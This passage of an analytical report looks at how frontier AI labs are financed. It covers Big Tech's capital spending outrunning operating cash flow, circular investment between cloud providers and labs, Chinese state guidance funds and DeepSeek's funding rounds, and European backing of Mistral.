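Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres from their own operations and have plenty left. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated when this would end by fitting separate constant growth rates to the combined operating cash flow and the combined cash capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It used quarterly figures from the companies' filings, from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%.

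If capital expenditure keeps growing by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow rises by 38% a year. At that rate, a company that spends half of its operating cash flow on data centres would be spending all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI estimated that the five companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different quarter moved the date to between the second and fourth quarters. The estimate only extends past trends and does not try to predict how much extra cash the new data centres will earn.

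The companies differ widely, and two of them reported negative free cash flow much earlier than their trends implied.

| Company | Crossing point on Epoch AI's trend | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already passed | Negative in the 2026 financial year |
| Amazon | About the time of the estimate | −$42.4bn in the 12 months to September 2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$5.9bn in Q2 2026, −$9.1bn in Q3 |
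| Meta | Q3 2027 | +$0.8bn in Q2 2026, −$2.1bn in Q3 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | Still positive in Q3 2026 |

A single quarter of negative free cash flow does not prove a lasting shift. Alphabet had its first ever in the second quarter of 2026, but over the twelve months to September it still had a surplus of $19.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The third quarter also looked worse because of items such as unpaid customer bills and growing inventory. Inventory had risen from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the start of the year. Rijo calculates that such items took $21.2 billion more out of cash flow than they had a year earlier. Without that change, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $12 billion.

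Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion on capital projects in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026. Its operations brought in about $180 billion in cash in the year to September, and would have to bring in two-thirds more to pay for the 2027 projects.

Amazon's free cash flow fell faster. It was $1.2 billion for the year to March, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). For the year ending six months later, Amazon (2026) reported a deficit of $42.4 billion, mostly because of AI. The Next Web article also cites a Reuters estimate that the five companies' capital expenditure will rise by $1.57 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow between 2025 and 2027.

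Microsoft's cash flow covers less of its investment than the table suggests. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (Cailian Press, 2026) contrasts the company's positive free cash flow with that of the other large cloud companies. But Microsoft leases more of its capacity than they do, and leases require little cash upfront. Including leases, its capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2025 was $37.5 billion, already more than its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion.

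### The return to outside investors

The companies have filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. In the 2024 financial year, new borrowing by the five equalled 9% of their capital expenditure, according to FactSet (2026). By mid-2026 it was 32%, and their total debt had reached about $700 billion. They had also made some $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear on their balance sheets as debts. Alphabet announced a share sale of almost $85 billion in June 2026, the largest by any listed company. In the third quarter it sold another $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, raising more than four times what it needed to cover that quarter's deficit. It bought back none of its own shares that quarter.

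By Jensen's reasoning, this should restore some discipline. The effect depends on how close each company is to the most that lenders will accept. Four of the five owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They could borrow much more before their credit ratings suffered, so lenders have little reason to question a particular lab. The exception is Oracle, whose capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow in the 2026 financial year. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above speculative grade, citing the spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers.

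Investors seem willing to tolerate negative free cash flow as long as they believe in the growth it pays for. In July, Meta's shares fell 7.5% after it reported a 91% drop in quarterly free cash flow, while Microsoft's shares rose nearly 9% on fast cloud growth, according to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*. In October, Meta's free cash flow turned negative, but its shares rose more than 5% after hours, which Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes to revenue growth and the reception of Meta's new AI tools. Amazon's shares fell 7% after hours because investors worried about both its cash and its core business, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

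Investors reacted worst to Alphabet, whose shares closed down 12.64% the day after its results, as EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports. Part of the fall was probably due to Search, where revenue grew 12% instead of the 15% analysts expected. A lower share price matters more to Alphabet now than when it was buying back its own shares, because it has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, which dilutes existing shareholders further.

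Meta is preparing to raise money without giving investors a vote. Its own forecasts imply that it will need hundreds of billions of dollars from outside, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). It used to buy back shares to offset the new ones it gave employees, which protected Zuckerberg's voting majority, but it has bought none for four quarters because it wants the cash for AI. In October it announced a class of non-voting shares, which it can use to raise capital, buy companies and pay staff.

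Meta's plan to issue non-voting shares followed months of difficult negotiation, during which the directors reviewing it discussed resigning. Meta's need for capital only partly explains the plan. A company filing shows that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. The plan would also let him sell shares to pay a proposed Californian wealth tax while keeping his votes. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that union pension funds and other shareholders have sued to stop it. If the plan goes ahead, investors can still refuse to buy the new shares, but buying them will give them no more power over Meta's spending.

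None of this puts the labs in immediate danger, because training frontier models costs much less than the parents' total AI budgets. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, less than a fifth of the cash Alphabet's operations bring in each year. If Alphabet could not sell another bond, it could build fewer data centres for cloud customers and keep training Gemini, its main family of models. This protection would not last forever if training costs kept growing quickly. A lab that cost $34 billion in 2025 and doubled its costs every year would cost more in 2028 than Alphabet's operations now bring in annually. UBS also thinks pressure on cash has raised the risk that AI spending will be lower in 2028 than in 2027.

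### The case that this is ordinary business

A company can spend more than it earns because it has found good investments. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thinks Alphabet has plenty of demand but a problem paying for its expansion. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, and its profit margin rose to 36.2%. Revenue at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%, and the company's *FY27 Q1* results show $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come.

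These figures make it hard to call the spending wasteful overall in Jensen's sense. The oil companies he described had plenty of cash but few good projects, whereas the cloud companies have customers who have already signed contracts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. The cloud companies also remain profitable, partly because they pay for chips at once but spread the cost in their accounts over the five or six years they expect to use them. If chips lasted only three or four years, as the investor Michael Burry has argued, current profits would be overstated. Rental and resale prices of older Nvidia chips have held up so far, which supports the longer estimate, but computing is scarce now and prices may fall if there is a glut.

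The evidence for demand supports the case for data centres more than the case for the labs that share them. A cloud company can earn a good return by renting chips to other developers even if its own models lose money. Google Cloud cannot rent out the chips that Google's researchers use for training, so an internal lab costs its parent more when computing is scarce. Outsiders cannot tell from the accounts whether an independent investor would consider the lab worth that cost.

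The parent may still have a sound commercial reason to pay more than an independent investor would. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter. If a frontier model kept competitors from taking even 10% of that profit, it would be worth almost $16 billion a year to Alphabet. An investor in a separate company that trained the same model would receive none of that benefit. Alphabet could therefore act purely for profit and still fund a lab that ordinary investors would have closed.

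Meta's case is weaker because it has no large cloud business to absorb spare capacity. It released what Gerut calls its first frontier model only in October 2026, after years of heavy spending. When analysts asked Zuckerberg in April about the return on Meta's investment, he called it "a very technical question". He has also said a cloud business was "definitely on the table". FactSet links a 17% rise in Meta's shares in the first half of July to press reports that month of such a plan. Investors apparently liked the idea of Meta renting its chips to outsiders, which suggests they doubted whether it could use them all profitably itself. But AI also improves Meta's advertising, and its revenue grew 26% in the third quarter.

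### How a stake can pay for itself

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have put most of their money for frontier labs into companies they do not control. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Alphabet are both large investors in Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, which gives it an interest in three frontier labs, including its own. 정 (2026) reports in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* that Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic both lost value in the third quarter.

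Technology giants differ from a Gulf fund because they also sell the labs computing, which is what the labs need most. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it on that company's cloud services. At a 40% profit margin, the cloud company makes $3.2 billion on those sales, so the net cost of its stake is $6.8 billion. That margin is realistic, since AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 39%. A lab that rents computing in bulk can probably negotiate a discount, which would lower the margin.

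The recovered $3.2 billion counts as a return on the investment only if the investment caused the sales. The lab might have bought the same services from the cloud company anyway with someone else's money, or the company might have sold the same capacity to another customer. The table shows the result if the shares themselves are worth $7.5 billion.

| What would have happened without the investment | Extra cloud profit | Shares plus extra profit | Worth paying $10bn? |
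|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity would have stood empty | $3.2bn | $10.7bn | Yes |
| The lab would have bought half as much anyway | $1.6bn | $9.1bn | No |
| Other customers would have taken it all at the same price | 0 | $7.5bn | No |

The calculation slightly understates the benefit in the top row, because a company that already has a data centre must pay for the building whether or not it finds a customer. But the bottom row is closer to conditions in 2026, when cloud companies could sell nearly all the capacity they built. When demand is that strong, a cloud company gains little by investing in a lab to win its business, so it has to justify the stake mostly by the value of the shares. A stake helps sales more when capacity is plentiful or when two cloud companies are competing for the same lab.

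A technology giant's sales to an AI lab can far exceed its investment in the lab. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity running on Nvidia chips. If Microsoft earned the same margin as AWS, its profit on that contract would be almost $12 billion, more than twice its investment. An outsider looking only at the price Microsoft paid for its shares could easily mistake the purchase for a subsidy.

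### Why finance a rival?

Alphabet trains some of the best models in the world, but it has reasons beyond cloud profits to help fund Anthropic, a competitor. Its stake serves as insurance, because if Anthropic wins customers from Google, Alphabet loses some revenue but its Anthropic shares rise in value. Alphabet also sells the chips it designs, known as TPUs, and Anthropic was among the first large outside customers. Having a leading developer train on TPUs helps to persuade other buyers that they are a serious alternative to Nvidia's chips. Tencent and Alibaba, which also train models, have likewise bought stakes in Chinese start-ups.

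Amazon has less to lose from strong independent labs because it makes money from selling their models. Bedrock, its AI model service for businesses, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with several Chinese models. If no single lab dominates, none can easily dictate terms to Amazon.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI because it was afraid of falling behind. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. A month later, Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI. The email, which became public in 2024 through an American antitrust case against Google, is better evidence of motive than any calculation from the price. It shows that Microsoft wanted something besides a gain on the shares, but not that it accepted a lower return overall, since falling behind Google would have cost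 it money too.

Nvidia has the clearest interest in keeping many labs in business. Google relies largely on its own chips, and other cloud companies are developing theirs. If one or two of them came to dominate AI, Nvidia would lose many of its customers and have less bargaining power with the rest. It may therefore accept a poor return on shares in an independent lab to preserve a market for its chips. Like MGX, Nvidia owns shares in several labs and can let one fail, provided that lab's customers do not move to a lab that uses another company's chips.

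### Circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because the money a technology company invests in a lab comes back to it as revenue. They argue that this revenue makes demand for AI look larger than it is and so attracts more investment. In September 2025, for instance, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI built data centres filled with Nvidia's chips. The companies later replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of shares.

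The critics are right that such revenue is poor evidence of demand. In the invented example, the $8 billion of cloud sales shows only that the lab spent money the cloud company had given it. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of a company's AI revenue is like this. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX's filing does not identify its AI customers' industries, and the analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology sector. Rising valuations of labs can also inflate their backers' profits. Amazon's net income for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments, although it reports the gain separately from operating income.

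But a circle of payments cannot keep an unprofitable lab going by itself. The cloud company in the example spends $4.8 billion on chips, power and staff to provide $8 billion of services, and the lab spends the other $2 billion of the investment elsewhere. After one round, the company has paid out $6.8 billion more than it has received. If it repeats the investment every year, its losses grow, and eventually someone outside the circle has to pay. In the November 2025 deal, Microsoft and Nvidia's investments could cover at most half of what Anthropic had promised to spend on Azure. The rest had to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

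Customers now pay for much of the labs' spending. OpenAI's revenue covered almost 40% of its costs in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs. Cloud companies supplied less than a quarter of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. The criticism that technology giants' cash shields labs from investors therefore applies more to the labs' early years, when a few technology companies supplied most of their money, than to Anthropic in 2026.

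A more lasting problem is that a supplier may find it hard to let a large customer fail. Suppose a lab has promised to buy another $30 billion of computing, on which its cloud company expects a profit of $12 billion. If the lab closes and the capacity stands empty, the cloud company loses that profit and still has to pay for the data centres. Putting several billion dollars more into the lab would then be rational, even if the lab's shares had become worthless. This is the refinancing problem that Dewatripont and Maskin described, with a supplier as the funder. The problem disappears if other customers will take the capacity at the same price, so a cloud company is most likely to rescue a lab during a slump in demand for computing.

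In such a slump, Oracle would have the most to lose of any supplier and might also be the least able to help. FactSet traces much of Oracle's debt to its contracts to build capacity for OpenAI. Oracle has also signed data centre leases that run for 15 to 19 years and add up to almost three times its planned capital expenditure for the 2027 financial year. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to find other tenants or keep OpenAI going. It would need to borrow to do either, and its credit rating is close to speculative grade.

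## Does Chinese state money keep more AI developers alive?

Five independent start-ups lead AI development in China: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. They compete with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, which pay for their own models with money from their older businesses. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months.

The Chinese government openly wants AI that does not depend on American technology, so its strategic motives are easier to establish than a Gulf fund's. It is harder to tell whether its money has been decisive for any developer.

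### From national funds to start-ups

China's central government rarely buys shares in start-ups directly. It works mostly through government guidance funds, which use public money to draw private money into favoured industries. These funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an essay that draws on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up staff. The figure covers money pledged, which may not all have been paid out, and includes some infrastructure funds. Nearly a quarter of guidance fund money between 2000 and 2023 went to companies connected with AI.

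China's chip industry has had a national fund, which investors call the Big Fund, since 2014. It raised 138.7 billion yuan at first, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. When it began talks with DeepSeek in 2026, it had not publicly backed any other developer of large language models, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*.

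In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, two Chinese ministries set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan. It backs young companies across the industry, from computing and data to applications. Angela Zhang, a law professor, writes in The Wire China that the 60 billion yuan came out of the Big Fund's third round, so adding the two funds together counts that money twice.

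Less than a year later, the government launched a venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. The national fund invests in three regional funds, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, typically run by private venture capital firms, and these smaller funds buy shares in companies. Other investors can join along the way, and the government hopes to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private money over the fund's lifetime.

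With so many levels, it can be hard to tell who decided to support a company and why. A private manager may have chosen it for profit, using money a ministry supplied for a national goal. But Wang notes that the officials behind guidance funds often attach strong conditions and sometimes veto or select investments themselves.

### Why other money had shrunk

Foreign investors once funded much of China's technology industry. Wang reports that deals involving them made up 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018, but roughly 20% by 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars brought in nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. Tension between China and the United States had already put many investors off by August 2023, when President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. The limits did not take effect until January 2025, but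 many firms withdrew or shrank their Chinese operations before then.

Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap, partly because of their own government. In 2018 regulators restricted the wealth management products that had supplied most domestic private money. In 2021 they began a campaign against the large internet companies by fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and later forced the ride-hailing company DiDi off the New York Stock Exchange. The United States was also threatening to expel Chinese companies from its exchanges over auditing standards. Investors thus lost their usual way of selling their stakes in successful start-ups. Venture fundraising in 2024 was the lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money.

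Until 2025, state money seems to have replaced lost private investment more than it added to the total. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites figures from the data company PitchBook that show government-linked investors taking part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. But total investment in Chinese AI has been only about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of its 2021 peak of $23.3 billion. The deal count also exaggerates the state's role, because it includes rounds in which a government fund supplied only a small part of the money.

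The Chinese government has also made its own money harder to replace. In April 2026, according to Lazarus, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its clearance. If one of them took state money because it could not take American money, the state's investment might count as decisive, but the state would have helped create the need for it. Allowing more foreign investment could have kept that developer going without public money, although American rules would still have blocked much of the investment from the United States.

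### What the state owns

A company's list of direct shareholders may show none of this. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) used Chinese corporate filings to trace the five start-ups' shareholders to their ultimate owners, as of 6 August 2026. Multiplying the holdings along a chain gives the ultimate owner's share. For example, a city government that owned 30% of a fund that owned 10% of a start-up would have a 3% share of the start-up.

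Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body, but WireScreen traced 18.1% of the company to eighteen government bodies that hold it indirectly. The largest of these holders is the national pension fund, with 7.4%, and the smallest is a district office, with 0.1%. The pension fund's stake makes the 18.1% weaker evidence of strategic support, because the fund holds two-fifths of that total and has good reason to seek a high return. WireScreen lists guidance funds (3.6%) and state enterprises (4.5%) separately and does not add either figure to the 18.1%.

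| Developer | Traced to government bodies | Founders' holding | Technology giants with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | 81.6% | Tencent |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | 51.8% | Tencent, Alibaba |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | 30.2%, among eight allied shareholders | Tencent, Alibaba |
| MiniMax | No figure | 22.7% of shares, with most of the votes | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
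| StepFun | State investors, size unknown | No current figure | Tencent |

China's national AI fund holds 0.28% of DeepSeek. In August this was reportedly the only outside stake with voting rights. The stake could not have given the state control, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of the company and kept the voting rights to the other investors' stakes.

Except for MiniMax, these figures cover only the companies' Chinese operating businesses. Foreign venture funds have often held their shares in a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Chinese filings do not cover these parent companies, so the state's share of a whole group may differ from its share of the Chinese business. A government body that owns part of a fund invested in a start-up may also have no say in how the start-up is run.

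### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek became one of the world's best-known AI developers before it took any outside money. Liang founded it in 2023 and paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which Fortune (2026) describes as its owner. DeepSeek began looking for investors in April 2026, and the sums were small at first. The Decoder mentions at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. The Financial Times reports that Liang initially wanted only a nominal amount, to put a price on his researchers' share options and stop competitors from hiring the researchers away.

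In May, journalists disagreed about who would lead DeepSeek's funding round. The Financial Times, citing four sources, reported that the Big Fund was in talks and seeking to lead it. Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) cited one source who named the national AI fund as a possible lead investor. Lazarus wrote that the government had already paid. The Information reported that Liang planned to invest the most himself, and he did, supplying around 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. Shortly before the round closed, Tencent was considering investing 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek slated to draw $7 billion in maiden fundraising, sources say*.

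The national AI fund put in only 1 billion yuan, according to Sun's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). That was 2% of the round and about 3% of the money that did not come from Liang. The figure is consistent with the ownership records. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites a filing from an indirect investor, a luggage maker, that valued DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan after the round. At that valuation, 1 billion yuan would buy just under 0.29% of the company.

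The Big Fund is the main backer of the national AI fund, so the May reports may have described the same public money under two names. Either the reports overestimated the state's contribution or the plan changed as other investors competed to join.

DeepSeek set unusually harsh terms for every investor except the state. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that other investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang, accept no votes and wait five years before selling. The national AI fund invested directly, with a vote and no waiting period. Sun adds that Liang's team insisted on knowing who was behind every participating fund. DeepSeek could hardly have made such demands if it had needed a government rescue.

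The state took a larger part in the second round. DeepSeek raised $15 billion, nearly twice its first target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found two state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, in the corporate records in November. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money and now owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek. If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, a figure Yicai Global cites from earlier reports, China Mobile paid about 8 billion yuan, or eight times what the national AI fund had paid in June. But Tencent and CATL each paid more than China Mobile, and so many investors wanted to join that DeepSeek raised its target twice, so others would almost certainly have supplied the money if the state had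 not.

Zhang thinks the government wants DeepSeek to design its models for Chinese chips, and that it is naive to see the state's stake in the company as simple support for a national champion. Developers around the world who use those models would then have a reason to buy Chinese hardware. This is a plausible strategic benefit, and the state could seek it even from a company that did not need money. However, the shares were not necessary to get DeepSeek to support Chinese chips, since it had adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested.

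### Competitors as shareholders

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both train frontier models themselves. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax. Its stake in Moonshot may be larger, but reports range from around 15% to 36%, and the company has confirmed neither figure.

Alibaba, Tencent and CATL have reasons for investing similar to those of Amazon and Microsoft. Zhang writes that Alibaba has paid for some of its stakes in start-ups partly with credits for its cloud services, which tie the start-up to Alibaba's data centres and cost Alibaba less than their face value. Tencent has offered DeepSeek's model in its Yuanbao app since February 2025, so it benefits when DeepSeek improves. CATL wants to sell energy storage to AI data centres.

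This money can keep a start-up going, but Tencent, like MGX and Nvidia, owns shares in several competing developers, so it can let one fail and still have a stake in the others. Some of the failed developer's customers might even move to Tencent's own models.

### Patient at the top, impatient below

National guidance funds have nominal lifetimes of 15 to 20 years, and the Communist Party leadership has called for more "patient capital". Wang argues that local governments don't invest with this patience. Local officials change posts every three to five years and need results before their next review. They often require a company to invest in the local economy in return for their money, so the company may put staff and cash into a visible local project instead of longer-term research.

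The private managers at the bottom are in a hurry too. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. In roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable as well. If a company sells shares for 100 million yuan with interest of 8% a year and misses a five-year deadline, it owes the investor 147 million yuan, probably when it can least afford to pay. Under guidance from China's highest court, investors must use this right within six months, so each has a reason to demand payment before the others do. Investors have pursued founders' personal assets, and founders who cannot pay may be put on a national blacklist of debtors.

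Founders face nearly the opposite of Kornai's soft budget constraint, because they expect investors to pursue them after a failure rather than rescue them. They may therefore prefer quick, modest projects, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. State money on these terms could push a struggling developer out of frontier training sooner.

Short postings could also have the reverse effect. An official who will move on in two years may prefer to keep a weak company going until then because, as Guriev argued, closing it means admitting a loss. Wang's essay does not measure how often local governments refinance failing AI companies and how often they demand their money back, so the net effect on exits is unclear.

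The clauses probably matter least to the strongest developers. The 80% figure covers Chinese venture and private equity deals in general, and DeepSeek imposed a five-year wait on its investors when other companies were promising theirs an exit. A start-up with less bargaining power has to accept the usual terms, and a listing deadline gives it a strong reason to go public early.

### Entry, price cuts and exits

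Wang counted at least 130 large language models from Chinese companies by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total. Many were nearly identical. The competition, known as the Hundred Model War, cut more than 90% off the price that developers charge other businesses to use their models. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called it "a significant waste of resources", and President Xi Jinping called for an end to disorderly price competition.

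Wang attributes such crowding largely to the state. When the central government names a priority, local governments, private funds and founders all move towards it. But this explanation does not fit the timing of language models very well, because the national AI fund and the 100 billion yuan venture fund both came after the 130 models. Local guidance funds were already investing by 2023, but that many companies would probably have entered anyway after ChatGPT's release, and the largest could pay for their own models.

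The argument works better for humanoid robots. The industry ministry published guidelines for them in November 2023, local governments set up dedicated funds, and more than 150 manufacturers had entered within two years. State money probably multiplied the number of manufacturers. Wang expects AI to develop like Chinese electric vehicles, where a few strong exporters emerged from many subsidised companies.

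The price cuts are also weak evidence of state subsidy. Alibaba or ByteDance can sell AI below cost and cover the loss from other businesses, while an efficient developer may have lower costs. A start-up with neither advantage earns less from each customer and has less to spend on its next model, so the price war probably made some start-ups drop out sooner. Prices have since started to rise. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek decided in 2026 to charge more, in line with other Chinese developers.

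Some model developers dropped out despite the state's support for the industry. Baichuan and 01.AI, two start-ups from the 2023 boom, reportedly gave up frontier training. Wang writes that many other model companies have accepted lower valuations, changed their business or closed. She also cites a figure of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered in two years, but nearly all must have been small businesses that never trained a large model. Wang argues that competition which ruins individual companies still spreads cheap AI through the economy, so the government was probably willing to let most model developers drop out.

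### Could the leaders have survived without it?

Founder wealth explains DeepSeek's survival better than state money does. Liang alone funded the company for about three years, and he invested twenty times as much as the national AI fund did in the June round.

Zhipu and MiniMax raised money from the public by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. By mid-June, Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang and Chen. MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion, about $2 billion, in July. State money may have mattered more in Zhipu's early years, but since the listing the company has been able to sell shares to the public.

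Moonshot received more visible state support. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that a Beijing AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile all became shareholders in the spring. It quotes a researcher who said that such investments go beyond commercial returns, and that state investors also bring computing power and data. For a developer short of chips, that help could be worth more than cash. But the venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company, led the round, and private investors were paying very high prices. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $300 million in June. *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) gives a valuation of $50 billion by September, more than 160 times that revenue. Moonshot could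 probably have replaced its state investors, perhaps at a lower price.

StepFun is the most likely of the five to have depended on the state. iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reports that its revenue in 2025 was almost 500 million yuan and that it raised more than 20 billion yuan in two rounds in the first five months of 2026. Shanghai state funds and the state-owned insurer China Life joined the first round, and Hong Kong's government investment company joined the second. However, the second round also included ZTE and several phone and component manufacturers. StepFun specialises in AI for phones, cars and other devices, so these companies had commercial reasons to invest. Nobody has published how much each investor paid or whether the manufacturers would have invested without the state.

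The government can also help developers without investing in them. In June 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange opened a route to listing for AI companies that do not yet have much revenue (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). DeepSeek plans to list there. Regulators can also hold a company back. Moonshot, for example, had to move its legal base to China before it could apply to list in Hong Kong. Investors still decide whether a developer is worth funding, but the state strongly influences which developers can list.

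State money therefore probably prevented few exits among the five leaders, though StepFun may be an exception. Private investors were competing to buy shares in 2026, so state funds rarely needed to rescue a developer. In a slump, Shanghai's officials might have to choose between paying for StepFun's next model and writing off their earlier investment.

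## Would European and American governments keep a failing AI company alive?

No European or American government has yet rescued a failing frontier developer. European public money has gone mainly into Mistral, a Paris company that private investors also wanted to own. In the United States, the argument since late 2025 has been about whether OpenAI's investors can count on the government if the company runs out of money.

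### Who pays for Mistral

Mistral, founded in 2023 by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, is known for open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-manufacturing machines, led the round. The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts ASML's contribution at €1.3 billion, more than three-quarters of the total. The French state's part was small, since its investment bank, Bpifrance, shared the other €400 million with six private investors.

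A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The table sorts the investors in both rounds. The list for the second round comes from Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

| Kind of investor | September 2025 (€1.7bn) | September 2026 (€3bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and technology companies | ASML (lead), Nvidia | Samsung (lead), ASML, Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures |
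| Public bodies | Bpifrance | Scaleup Europe Fund (co-lead), Bpifrance, Luxembourg, Belfius |
| Private financial investors | Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Lightspeed | The same five, PSG Equity (co-lead), Advent, BlackRock funds and others |

Belfius is a Belgian state-owned bank. The Scaleup Europe Fund is only partly public, because it combines EU and private money and a private firm, EQT, manages it. Mistral has not disclosed how much each investor invested in its 2026 round. Even a fifth of the fund's planned size of about €5 billion would have covered only a third of the round.

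The €21 billion valuation includes €3 billion of new money, so investors valued the existing company at about €18 billion, roughly 54% more than a year earlier. PSG, Advent and BlackRock had no obvious political reason to pay that much. If they bought on the same terms as the public bodies, their investment suggests the public bodies didn't overpay. The European market test would also require the private stakes to be significant.

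ASML and Samsung have clearer reasons to accept a lower return on their shares. ASML is a customer of Mistral, and Samsung plans to use Mistral's AI to improve its chip manufacturing. Either company could have bought the software without investing, but a shareholder has more say over what Mistral develops and can help keep it in business. If Mistral ran short of money, these two might invest again before any government did, though they would have less reason to if another developer could offer them the same service.

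### Support by purchase

A government can also support a developer by becoming its customer. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement that gives it and related public bodies access to Mistral's models. Such an agreement sets the terms for future orders but does not guarantee Mistral a large income.

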